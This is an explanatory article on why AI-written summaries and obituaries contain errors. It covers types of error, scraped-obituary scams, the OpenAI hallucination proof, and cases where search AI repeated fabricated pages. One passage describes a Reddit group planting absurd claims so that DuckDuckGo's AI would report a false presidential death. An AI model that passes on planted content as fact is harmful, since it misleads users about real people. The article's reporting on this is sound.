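# The Reliability of AI-Generated Summaries and Obituaries

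## What counts as an error in an AI-written summary or obituary?

An AI-generated summary is a language model's condensed version of other material, such as a news story, a long report, a page of search results or a person's life. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and search engines use them to write the short answers that now appear above their links. Some people use the same tools to draft obituaries, and some websites use them to rewrite obituaries published elsewhere.

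Most text in AI-written summaries and obituaries reads well, but part of it is false or misleading, and the prose gives little hint which part. It isn't always obvious what counts as an error, because a sentence can match its source and still be false, and a paragraph of true sentences can mislead.

### How a language model writes

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot for an obituary of her mother, a retired nurse called Ruth Calloway. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the obituary is finished. After "She was born in", the model gives much of the probability to places, months and years, and after "March", to numbers that could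 be a day or a year. This process produces a date in the right form and in the right place in the sentence without checking a birth register.

Training does not give a language model a test for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model first learns from fluent text in which no label marks a statement as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also got the title of his dissertation wrong.

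A model that predicts text well will usually get "Paris is the capital of France" right, because people write that far more often than they write the alternatives. It is more likely to get a fact wrong when few people have written it down, which is true of most facts in an obituary.

### Memory, search and supplied sources

A model can take the content of a summary from three places, and what a checker can do depends on which.

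If the model writes only from what it learned in training, the text has no source attached. The checker has to find evidence independently, such as a death certificate, a relative's account, or a newspaper archive.

If the model searches first, its answer usually includes links, and a checker can open each linked page to see whether the claim is there. An answer is *grounded* when the pages or documents it cites fully support it. A grounded answer can still be wrong if a cited page is wrong or is about a different Ruth Calloway.

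If the user supplies the source, such as two pages of family notes, the checker can compare the draft with it. This is the easiest comparison of the three, though it cannot reveal mistakes in the notes. A model can also fill a gap in the notes with something from its training, so one paragraph may need both kinds of check.

A chatbot with good general knowledge will not necessarily summarise a document well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores these skills separately. The memory test uses questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, the search test gives the model a search tool, and the document test checks whether a long answer stays within a supplied text. OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on memory (57.1% to 30.7%) but lost to it on documents (36.2% to 69.9%). Newer models have since replaced both, but a reversal that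 large is a reason not to assume that a model good at one task will be good at the other.

### Factual and faithful

A statement is *factual* if it is true and *faithful* if the source supports it. Suppose the family's notes give Calloway's birth year as 1941, but her birth certificate correctly gives 1940. In an obituary based on those notes, 1941 would be faithful but not factual, and 1940 would be factual but not faithful.

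- "She was born in 1941" is faithful and not factual.
- "She was born in 1940" is factual and not faithful.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example of the second kind. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is unfaithful to the passage, though true. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of errors across several writing tasks, likewise counts an unfaithful statement in a summary as a hallucination even when it is true.

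A true statement that departs from the notes still counts as an error, because a checker who has only the notes cannot tell a lucky correction from an invention. If the model departed from the year 1941 given in the notes, it may also have departed from them elsewhere and introduced mistakes.

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" should mean. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factuality and reserves the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with material the user supplied. Under this definition, if a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics host, the answer is false, because Paris hosted the 2024 games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training text. If a supplied document places the 2024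 games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but still counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

They argue that the two faults need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less, but it needs newer information to answer correctly about Paris. This gives developers a good reason to keep the terms separate, but the distinction helps a family or an editor much less, because they cannot inspect the training text. (Bang and colleagues cannot fully inspect it either, so they build their tests from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.) The broader sense of hallucination, a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its source, is more useful for checking an obituary.

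Some cases remain doubtful even when the source is available. Calloway's notes have "Duluth" and the draft has "Duluth, Minnesota". Most readers would welcome the addition, but it is wrong if she came from Duluth, Georgia. Bao and colleagues created two labels for such cases: "benign" for additions that general knowledge or logic supports, and "questionable" for passages on which people reasonably differ. Their 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries on which automatic checkers had tended to disagree. Working alone in the first round, the annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 once "questionable" became an option.

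### The kinds of error

People check a text claim by claim, where a claim is the smallest statement that can be checked as true or false by itself. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, use the term "atomic fact" for much the same thing, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. "Ruth Calloway, a retired nurse from Duluth, died on 3 March at 84" contains five claims: she was a nurse, she had retired, she came from Duluth, she died on 3 March, and she was 84. One of these can be wrong even if the other four are right.

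The table sets out seven kinds of error, using the same invented woman.

| Kind of error | What the notes or the record hold | What the draft has |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source | She died on 3 March. | "She died on 8 March." |
| Unsupported addition | Nothing about hobbies. | "She loved her garden." |
| Conflation | Another Ruth Calloway taught the piano. | "She nursed by day and taught piano in the evenings." |
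| Wrong attribution or altered quotation | Her son said: "She was stubborn about being kind." | "Her daughter called her 'stubborn but kind'." |
| Outdated fact | Her husband Tom died last year. | "Her husband, Tom, survives her." |
| Overgeneralisation | She opposed the closure of one ward. | "She opposed hospital closures." |
| Misleading omission | She left the hospital board during an inquiry that later cleared her. | "She left the hospital board during an inquiry into missing money." |

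No standard list of errors exists. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of the research, compares several lists that classify errors differently. One sorts them by whether they conflict with the source or merely lack support in it, and by how easy they are to spot. Another, made for summaries of conversations, has separate categories for wrong tense and for opinion stated as fact. The longest list for news is in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. It names 38 "failure modes", with examples that staff at 22 public broadcasters found in answers from four AI assistants. The categories overlap, so one bad sentence can belong to several.

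Contradictions and unsupported additions are the easiest errors to find, since a careful reader can compare each claim with the source. Conflation is harder to find because each claim may be correct on its own. Chiang and Lee had a model called Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley from Wikipedia passages. The biography said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. It still scored 100% on FActScore, a common measure of the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Chiang and Lee instead group all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then check the whole group against one person's page. This lowered the score of a biography of "John Hemming" that blended three men from 100% to 71%. The models are old by now, but a checker still needs to confirm that the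 dates belong to the same person, not just that each one appears somewhere on the web.

Even a small change to a quotation is an error, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The broadcaster that found the error thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from news outlets that had shortened the quotation. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the remark was correctly attributed in the article it cited.

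Outdated facts are a particular problem when someone dies, because a death makes many true sentences false at once. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor.

Overgeneralisation often comes from leaving out a limit on a claim. One answer in the broadcasters' collection gave seven cases of bird flu for "the UK and Europe" when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, describe the same error in summaries of studies, where a summary omits the conditions that limited a finding and so states it too broadly.

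Omission needs more care, since a summary has to leave most things out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the headline-and-picture previews that circulate on social media, proposes a workable test. It compares what a reader would conclude from the preview alone with what a reader would conclude from the full article. The omission misleads if the difference substantially changes what seems to have happened or what it implies. By that test, the sentence about the hospital board misleads, and leaving out Calloway's second job probably does not. In a real case from the broadcasters, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, but only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. A reader would conclude that climate change intensified 11% of the events, while the source supports something closer to 86% of those that could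 be assessed.

An omission also escapes the usual check, which is to verify each claim in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a missing fact leaves no words to verify. To find the omission, the checker has to start from the source and ask what the summary should have included.

### Four things that go by the name of obituary

What counts as an error depends partly on the type of text, and Wikipedia's essay on obituaries as sources points out that people use the word "obituary" for both paid notices and news.

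A *death notice* is a short announcement, usually written by the family or the funeral home and often paid for. A *news obituary* is an account of a life that journalists report and edit. The death notice is the older form. *Mourn Not! A History of Obituaries in American Newspapers* (Davidson, 2026) traces it to the Roman daily gazette of 59 BC, and dates its four-part pattern (the death, the life, the relatives, the funeral) to American papers of the 1930s and 1940s. *Down the rabbit hole of paid obits* (Noland, 2010), written from the obituary desk of the *Los Angeles Times*, distinguishes the two forms by who decides what goes in, which in a paid notice is the family. Leaving out a first marriage is a choice if the family does it, may be a mistake if a newspaper does it, and is certainly a mistake if a chatbot drops it from the family's draft without being asked.

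A *scraped obituary* is a page that a stranger assembles from material copied off the web, without the family's knowledge and usually to earn advertising money. Some of these sites have a language model reword the family's notice, which helps them avoid accusations of plain copying but can introduce errors. A *search summary* is the paragraph that a search engine or chatbot writes when someone looks up a name. It may draw on any of the other three, and it can read smoothly without showing that one of its sources was a scraped obituary.

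### Why obituaries are hard

An obituary contains more checkable details than its length suggests. *Construction of Genealogical Knowledge Graphs From Obituaries* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports 27,108 names and 25,557 family relationships in 1,700 annotated obituaries from the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, or about 16 names and 15 relationships each. If a draft had a 99% chance of getting each of those 31 items right, and errors were independent, about 27% of drafts would still contain at least one mistake, not counting errors in dates.

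Obituary conventions also make family relationships easy to misread. In "her sons, Dale (Mary) and Bruce (Diana)" the brackets hold the sons' wives, but in "born to William and Isabel (Starr)" they hold a maiden name. A study by He and colleagues found 7,504 names with brackets, about four in five of which held a spouse's name. It also found nearly 5,000 places where relatives share a surname printed only once, as in "grandsons Addison and Owen" followed by a single last name. A model that expands or shortens such a list can easily give someone the wrong spouse.

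Many of the facts in an obituary are not online. Davidson writes that for much of American history, newspapers never reported most deaths, which were recorded instead in family Bibles, church registers and probate files. The death of Stephen Heard, who had led the state of Georgia and was a lifelong friend of George Washington, appears only in family records. A retired nurse today may have left more records, but her brother's middle name and the year she changed hospitals are probably in family papers or somebody's memory. A web search can't settle such details, and the person who would have spotted most of the mistakes is dead, so the checker has to ask a relative.

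Other people then treat the text as a record. Genealogists do so warily. A contributor to Evidence Explained's *Newspaper obituary source as original or derivative* notes that the information may have passed through several people before a newspaper printed it, and a language model adds another step. Medical researchers have begun to use obituaries too. A study by He and colleagues built family trees from 12,407 of them for work on inherited disease. *Automated Extraction of Mortality Information From Publicly Available Sources* (Al-Garadi, LeNoue-Newton and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes US Food and Drug Administration staff, describes extracting names, dates and causes of death from online obituaries and memorial pages. The team did this because official American death data usually run at least nine months late and the national index can lag by two years. If such a system goes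 into regular use, a wrong date in an obituary could reach a drug-safety study well before the death certificate does.

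## What has gone wrong in AI-written obituaries and reports of death?

In September 2023, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried an obituary of Brandon Hunter, a former NBA basketball player who had collapsed and died that week, under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The text described him as having performed in "67 video games". Boing Boing's *MSN declared former NBA star Brandon Hunter useless at 42* (2023) quotes the opening sentence from an archived copy, according to which Hunter had "handed away". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article*, the piece came from a sports site called Race Track, under the byline "Editor", and Microsoft's news feed passed it on.

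Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, an opinion article by the journalism professor Charles Seife, makes a good case that the cause was an article spinner, though most early reports blamed AI. A spinner is an older, cruder kind of program that swaps words in somebody else's article for synonyms so that the copying is harder to trace. Seife found the probable original on a small site, TalkBasket.net, and compared the two articles.

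| TalkBasket.net | MSN |
|---|---|
| "dead at 42" | "useless at 42" |
| "talent led to his selection" | "expertise led to his choice" |
| "56th overall pick" | "56th general decide" |
| "played in 67 games" | "performed in 67 video games" |
| "17 points in a game against" | "17 factors in a recreation in opposition to" |

Nearly every replacement is a fair synonym for the original word in some other sense. "Useless" can replace "dead" when describing a battery, and "hand" can replace "pass" when the object is the salt. The spinner apparently could not determine which sense the sentence needed. A language model would be very unlikely to produce "handed away", because almost nobody has ever written it. Other articles that MSN ran the same week had the same fault, with General Motors changed to "Normal Motors" and its union to the "United Auto Staff".

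None of this proves that a spinner produced the MSN article, although Seife first says "probably" and later states it as fact. MSN declined to answer Seife's questions, and The Independent's *AI article announcing former NBA player’s death brands him ‘useless’* noted that Microsoft had not confirmed the use of AI. But the MSN article matches the TalkBasket article so closely that a spinner is by far the best explanation.

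The spinner damaged the English more than the facts. It preserved the 67 games, the 17 points, the 56th pick and the year 2004, and a patient reader could have worked out the rest. Seife then asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter, and it produced clean but clichéd prose with less reliable facts. One sentence credited Hunter with founding the Brandon Hunter Foundation, a charity offering sport and education to underprivileged children. Seife could find no such charity in federal tax filings, state charity registrations or other places where one would leave a trace.

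The only web page that mentioned the foundation was another obituary of Hunter, on a site called Kanwasinews9. It praised him for giving children "the hazard to be successful", where an earlier version presumably had "chance". Perhaps somebody had asked a chatbot for an obituary, received much the same invention, and put it through a spinner, a program that replaces words with synonyms. Seife does not settle where the text came from. A person who searched the web to confirm that the foundation existed could have found that page and looked no further.

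Today's models write even more smoothly than ChatGPT did in 2023, so their mistakes tend to be plausible, like the foundation, and are rarely as obvious as "useless at 42".

### Scraped obituaries

Families who have found false obituaries mostly describe readable pages with false facts. CNET's *Digital Grave-Robbing* reports on one about the reporter's sister, Jamie, who died of an aggressive lymphoma at 36 one morning in January 2025. An aunt found it online that afternoon. The obituary, bylined only "Ritesh", gave autism as the cause of death, described a funeral that had not yet taken place, and said "the entire music community" was in mourning.

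Parts of the page were right. Jamie was optimistic and did put effort into helping other people. The page also alluded repeatedly to health problems, and she did have a limp and a speech impediment from a stroke at 15. The reporter wonders whether the page was alluding to these. According to the reporter, the makers of such pages gather Facebook comments about a death and have a chatbot turn them into an obituary. This would explain the mix of accurate and inaccurate details, since friends writing to each other mention an illness or a habit without explaining it, and a chatbot asked for a complete obituary has to connect those details somehow. But nobody has seen the instructions behind Jamie's page, so the mention of autism could equally have been a person's guess.

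Beth Mazur died by suicide in December 2023. Days later, an organisation she had co-founded posted a message about her, and at least six obituaries then appeared on unrelated sites, reporting that both she and her former partner, Brian Vastag, were dead. Vastag was alive in Hawaii. The CNN report on the case, which East Idaho News carried as *Scammers posted obituaries declaring them dead. They were very much alive*, includes these pages among the fakes that target grieving people. Whoever or whatever wrote them may have taken both names from the same material and reported both people as dead. Since the pages share the same error, they seem more likely to have been copied from each other, or from one source, than to have made it separately.

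Deborah Vankin, a *Los Angeles Times* journalist, was alive and hurrying to a work meeting when her father rang to warn her that he had just read her obituary. Stein (2024), in *An American journalist read her own obituary online*, attributes such items to "obit pirates", who make articles and videos about deaths to earn advertising money. Vankin's family had published no death notice, so the obituary cannot have been a careless rewording of one.

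The Berkman Klein Center's *AI-written obituaries are compounding people’s grief* (2024) points to an article by Bridget Todd in *Fast Company* about how inaccurate, automatically generated obituaries harm people in mourning.

Fake obituaries are older than chatbots, so language models may not be behind all of these, although the timing of Jamie's page, a few hours after her death, suggests some automation. Elijah Dittersdorf, whose Los Angeles computer shop helps older people deal with scams, told CNET that he first noticed fake obituaries in 2019, when they were mostly about people with some name recognition. Chatbots make it easier to write one about somebody only a few hundred people knew.

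### How the scraped-obituary business works

Sophos' *Are Scammers Using AI to Enhance Fake Obituary Sites?*, which reports findings by Secureworks security researchers, describes scammers who start by watching Google's search trends for sudden interest in someone's obituary in the first hours or days after a death. Facebook posts are another signal. The CNET reporter followed dozens of announcements there and found that, within hours of a sincere post, about a dozen accounts were sharing links to obituaries of the same person.

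Speed matters because families rarely publish an obituary in the first day or two, when many people are already searching for one. A scammer who publishes early has almost no competition.

Next, the operators copy whatever is available. Jamie's page carried a real photograph of her, holding up a $20 bill with a beer nearby. They then rewrite the text, a step one operator described to the CNET reporter by phone. He gave his name as Harry John, lived in Nigeria, and had run a site called obitsfarewell.com for about six months. "I use ChatGPT any time I write anything concerning obits," he told the reporter. He got the news from a source he refused to name, had ChatGPT rework his text, published it through WordPress (a common program for running websites), and posted the link on Facebook. He insisted that he checked every item and that his pages were accurate.

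Chatbot makers have added some safeguards against false obituaries. Robert Wahl, a computer scientist at Concordia University Wisconsin, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to write his obituary. All three refused, on the ground that they could find no other obituaries of him. Such a refusal protects a living professor when the user supplies no text. It does much less against John's method, in which the user supplies a text about a death and asks for help with the wording, because that request looks like one from a grieving son.

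Scammers then need to attract visitors, most of whom come through search. Secureworks' researchers found scammers manipulating Google's ranking to get their pages near the top. When the CNET reporter searched for the names of people who had recently died, adding "death" or "obituary", the first results were always sites like these. Legitimate pages had usually replaced them a day or two later, but by then most people who were going to search had already done so.

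The money comes from advertising. One expert put the income at "pennies per page view", and the CNET reporter puts the scale of John's operation at $100 a week, which would take 10,000 views at one cent each. Some sites earn more from each visitor by sending them to fake virus warnings or unwanted software. Joshua Braun, who studies profit-driven hoaxes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, says many sites also make money by inflating their figures with automated traffic, which visits from real mourners help to hide from fraud-detection systems. The advertisers seldom know, because an advertisement may go through as many as five intermediaries before it reaches the page.

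Companies can also copy obituaries openly, as a business. Echovita, a Canadian company that gathers public obituaries, had a templated page about Jamie where visitors could buy a virtual candle for $8 for a month or $25 for "eternity". A representative told CNET that the company sets aside half of the money for the family, who can claim it by sending in a document such as a death certificate, but a family that has never heard of Echovita won't know to do so.

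No one knows how many sites publish AI obituaries. The CNET reporter found more than 20, some of which vanished or turned into pop-up advertisements within a day. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 49 unreliable AI-generated news sites in May 2023 and 1,200 by the time of the CNET article in 2025, but its counts include sites on any subject, not just obituaries.

This arrangement doesn't reward accuracy. The page earns the same whether it says Jamie died of lymphoma or of autism, and checking would take up the few hours in which the page is valuable to its operator. So better models may make fewer mistakes with the material they receive without making these pages more truthful.

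### False funerals and false deaths in search answers

A web page that almost nobody reads can still do damage if a search engine's AI uses it as a source. Jacklyn Bezos, the mother of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, died on 14 August 2025. A week later, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, described "unexpected appearances by Elon Musk and Eminem" at her funeral and added that Eminem had sung "Mockingbird". The funeral did not take place until the next day. It was a small service in West Miami, with no sign of either man.

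This case is easier to reconstruct than most. A *New York Post* article, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Google AI promotes fake overview of Bezos’ mom funeral with Eminem gig* (2025), traces part of the story to BBCmovie.cc, a site unconnected with the BBC that carried AI-generated pictures of Musk comforting a weeping Bezos. Another site had published a scene in which a man in a knitted hat takes off his dark glasses and turns out to be Eminem. Particle.news' *Google Corrects AI Overview That Falsely Claimed Eminem Performed*, a digest of the coverage, also mentions a Facebook post with more generated images.

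So Google's model probably summarised people who had made up the performance, rather than making it up itself. In the terms of the previous section, the summary was largely faithful to its sources but not factual. The published wording suggests that the model did hedge unevenly of its own accord, using "reports of" and "reportedly" for the two guests' appearances but no hedge for the song. Google corrected the result within days and told the *Daily Mail* that the "vast majority" of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it is little help when only fabricated pages have described an event so far, as is normal the day before a private funeral.

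In June 2026 somebody exploited this weakness on purpose. For a short time, the AI answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that President Trump and Vice President Vance had died of rabies. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) attributes the hoax to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members plant absurd claims where search tools will find them. A false report of a president's death should be easy to detect, because his actual death would lead every news site in the world. A similar hoax about a retired nurse should get past the software more easily.

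Some errors that look similar have different causes. Google's AI Overview declared the columnist Dave Barry dead in July 2025 because it had confused him with another man of the same name, according to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*. Google Search also showed a date of death for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 12 August 2026, but AI-written text may not have been involved. Android Authority (2026) found that someone had apparently vandalised Altman's Wikipedia page. Google takes the short descriptions it displays beside famous names from Wikipedia, so it could have copied the error without generating any text.

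### Celebrity death hoaxes

Some false reports of celebrity deaths in 2025 were deliberate hoaxes. Elmas (2025), in *Celebrity death hoaxes alive and thriving on social media*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, found dozens of Facebook pages claiming that celebrities such as the actor Jason Statham and the television personality Simon Cowell had died in accidents. Together the posts had tens of millions of views. In November, a picture of the actor Jackie Chan lying in bed convinced thousands of Facebook users that he was dead. He had been the subject of death hoaxes before.

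Smith (2025), in *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes*, interviewed several people who study hoaxes. They say the hoaxes make money much as the scraped obituaries do, by drawing people to a page full of advertisements or by building a following for an account that the owner can later sell. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter, a journalism institute, describes the Chan picture as the sort of image that AI makes easy to produce, and Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, thinks much of the material is now AI-generated, but neither gives a count. There were already several hoaxes about Chan in 2011, and by 2012 a website was producing fake celebrity news, including death notices, on request. AI has probably increased the number of hoaxes and improved their pictures, but the evidence for how much comes from experts' impressions.

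These hoaxes are a separate problem from the unreliability of AI-written text. A more reliable model might have left out the cause of death in Jamie's case. In Statham's case, a person had already decided to lie, so a better model would only have made the lie more convincing.

### Obituaries that families ask for

Families and funeral homes, who want obituaries to be accurate, also use these tools. In August 2025 the *Washington Post* reporter Drew Harwell found that funeral directors increasingly ask relatives whether they would like AI to write the obituary. FlowingData (2025) quotes the article's figure that an AI tool from one company, Passare, had written tens of thousands of obituaries across the United States in a few years. The figure comes from Passare's vice president of marketing. It suggests some demand for the tool but doesn't show whether the obituaries are any good.

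Many people use ChatGPT to write obituaries, but there are also specialised tools. Passare includes an obituary tool in the management software it sells to funeral homes. Start-ups are building generators that the public can use for a small fee, according to the same *Post* article, as quoted by Joe.My.God. (2025). In *Entrepreneur*, Jonathan Small described a free generator called Grace, in which users fill in a questionnaire about the dead person, upload photographs, and choose a tone such as "solemn", "humorous" or "epic".

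In *5 Ways AI Can Help You Personalize Obituaries for Families*, a sales post on Passare's own site, Chapman (2023) promises funeral homes "an excellent obituary every time". As evidence that families want this, Chapman cites a survey in which 54% of participants said they would get online help with a eulogy. But a eulogy is a speech, and online help need not involve AI. Chapman writes that Passare is "willing to bet" that the finding extends to obituaries.

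A more disinterested case comes from an obituary writer at the *Tampa Bay Times*, in an article for Poynter, which owns the newspaper. The writer counts the Hunter obituary as evidence against AI, but suggests that the technology may still be useful for the notices that families write for funeral homes or local papers. The writer argues that in the week after a death, people are dazed, have many arrangements to make, and have to write an obituary, which most of them have never done before.

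Allyse Worland, a funeral director in Indiana, told CNET that the families she meets are "completely stressed out" and that AI gives them one less thing to do. Jeff Fargo, who had ChatGPT write his mother's obituary, valued it for a different reason. "I just … emptied my soul into the prompt," he told the *Post*, as quoted in VICE's *AI Is Now Writing Obituaries*. He seems to have done much of the writing himself and used ChatGPT to organize it.

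The most common complaint is about stock praise. Muir's *The rise of the robot eulogisers* collects examples from eulogy generators, including "a magnetic personality" and a soul as deep as the seas its owner loved to explore. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, calls this a "flattening effect" in remarks reported by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Rise of AI Tools That Write About you when you die*. She worries that a generic memorial loses the particular person, and that people who hand over the task may miss some of the sorrow that helps them come to terms with a death.

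Stock praise in an AI-written obituary can shade into false factual claims. Newspapers have printed phrases like "beloved mother" for a century without scandal, and such phrases are dull but not usually false in any way a reader could check. Suppose Ruth Calloway's daughter types only that her mother was a nurse with two sons. If the draft adds "her warmth touched everyone she met", the daughter can keep or cut the line without making the record less accurate. But the draft might also add "she trained a generation of younger nurses", which is a claim about Calloway's work that her old colleagues will know to be true or false. Both sentences are soothing, and both are drawn from other people's obituaries. The Brandon Hunter Foundation may have arisen in this way, since many retired athletes do set up charities.

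It is hard to say how often this happens in the drafts that families commission. The *Post*'s users, Worland's families and the vendors report whether the tools were a relief, not whether the dates were right, and a family can be grateful for a draft that contains a mistake.

Some bereaved people would object to AI-written obituaries even if every draft were correct, because they value writing the obituary themselves. The CNET reporter who wrote Jamie's real obituary remembers the stress, but also sitting with the family looking for the right word for her laugh, until they settled on "hee-haw snort". The reporter thinks AI would have taken that time away from them. Becky Robison, who published a guide to writing obituaries, found writing her own parents' "very emotionally meaningful". FlowingData's writer would rather have a clumsy, incomplete obituary from someone who loved them than a polished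 one from a machine. Other people would rather use the time to sleep, and there is no reason to think either group is wrong about what it prefers.

After her brother died in May and she turned 80, Donna Guthrie began to wonder how people would remember her, so she asked ChatGPT to write her obituary, according to Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026). Requesting it while she was alive removes one of the main difficulties in checking an AI-written obituary, because Guthrie knows where she worked and whom she married and can cross out anything that didn't happen.

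## Why do language models invent or mix up facts about people?

Donna Guthrie can correct her own obituary because she remembers her life. A chatbot has only what its training text, a web search or Guthrie herself supplies, and it often writes a complete paragraph from very little information. Some of its false statements are inventions, such as a charity that never existed, and others are facts about somebody else.

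"Why Language Models Hallucinate," a 2025 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, is the most thorough explanation of why models invent facts. OpenAI's article of the same name is a plainer account of this work. The paper contains a proof about *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots, and an argument about the tests developers use to grade the finished chatbots.

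### From judging to writing

In what the researchers call the Is-It-Valid problem, a program has to sort fluent statements, half of them true and half false. They show that any base model can be used to do this sorting, and that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods.

To turn a model into a sorter, count the plausible false statements and call the number E. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, the sorter marks it valid, and otherwise invalid. The true half of the pile comes from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The false half is a random draw from the E false statements. The result is then:

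share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is, which needs some explaining below.

A sorter can go wrong by accepting false statements. If it accepts a tenth of them, each with a probability above 1/E, the model will write those statements more than a tenth of the time. A sorter can also go wrong by rejecting true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up a tenth of real text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its own output will consist of statements with equally low probability. True statements can account for at most V/E of the output, which is usually tiny, so nearly all of that tenth is false. The formula has a 2 because each half of the pile contributes only half of the sorting error.

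A birthday example can be used to check the formula. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects everything, including the true half of the pile, for an error rate of 50%. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and δ is zero in this case. The formula therefore predicts that at least 99.5% of the model's answers will be wrong. The actual share is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

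Calibration means the same here as in weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The proof requires only a weak version, in which statements above the threshold make up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. OpenAI's researchers give a good reason to expect this of base models. If the two shares differed much, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would make the model a better predictor, so its training would not be finished. Charts for GPT-4 are consistent with this, showing that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the later stages of training.

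The proof applies to models that predict new text well, whether or not they write one word at a time. A program could avoid writing falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents word for word, but it wouldn't predict new text well. Errors in the training text would probably make the problem worse.

Better models fix only some errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and found one. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the question had asked for an answer only if it knew.

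### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the proof gives a rule of thumb that the share of false answers should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text (*singletons*). If the training text gives birthdays for 10,000 people, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear only once, a base model that always answers should get at least roughly a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

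A method Alan Turing devised for estimating what is missing from a sample explains why those 2,000 birthdays matter even though the model has seen them. If a fifth of the entries in a hotel's guest book are surnames that appear only once, then about a fifth of the next guests will probably have surnames that are not in the book. Similarly, birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicate how many people's birthdays are missing from it, and a model that always answers has to guess those.

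The exact theorem is fussier. It counts mentions, not people. If the other 8,000 people's birthdays appeared five times each, there would be 42,000 mentions, and the singleton rate would be under 5%. The theorem also supposes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so that questions about Einstein come up often. With N mentions, it guarantees with at least 99% probability that:

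share of false answers ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 10,000 mentions, the third term is about 0.90, which is too large for the formula to guarantee any minimum error rate. With 100 million mentions, 20 million of them singletons, the term shrinks to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% minus δ. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this larger case, so the rule of thumb is close to the best possible there, but it is only an illustration in the smaller example.

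The theorem applies well to birthdays because any date is about as likely as another, and one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Other facts in an obituary are less arbitrary. A model that has read that Ruth Calloway was a nurse in Duluth can guess that she worked in a hospital, and guesses like that are often right. The theorem gives no error rate for them. It also counts a biography with any falsehood as one error, so a wrong middle name counts the same as an invented career.

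### Why private people are the typical case

Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it. They are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it might appear only once, and OpenAI's researchers give the example of one mentioned in an obituary. The problem is worse when a family asks a chatbot to write the obituary, because the document that might have contained the only mention does not exist yet.

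Language models can fail to recall even distinguished people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they could recall, without a web search, about 4,685 people and things. Each question gave the name and a short description, such as a job and employer, and offered "unknown" as a possible answer. Another model then judged whether each answer contained a specific, correct fact that the question had not given away.

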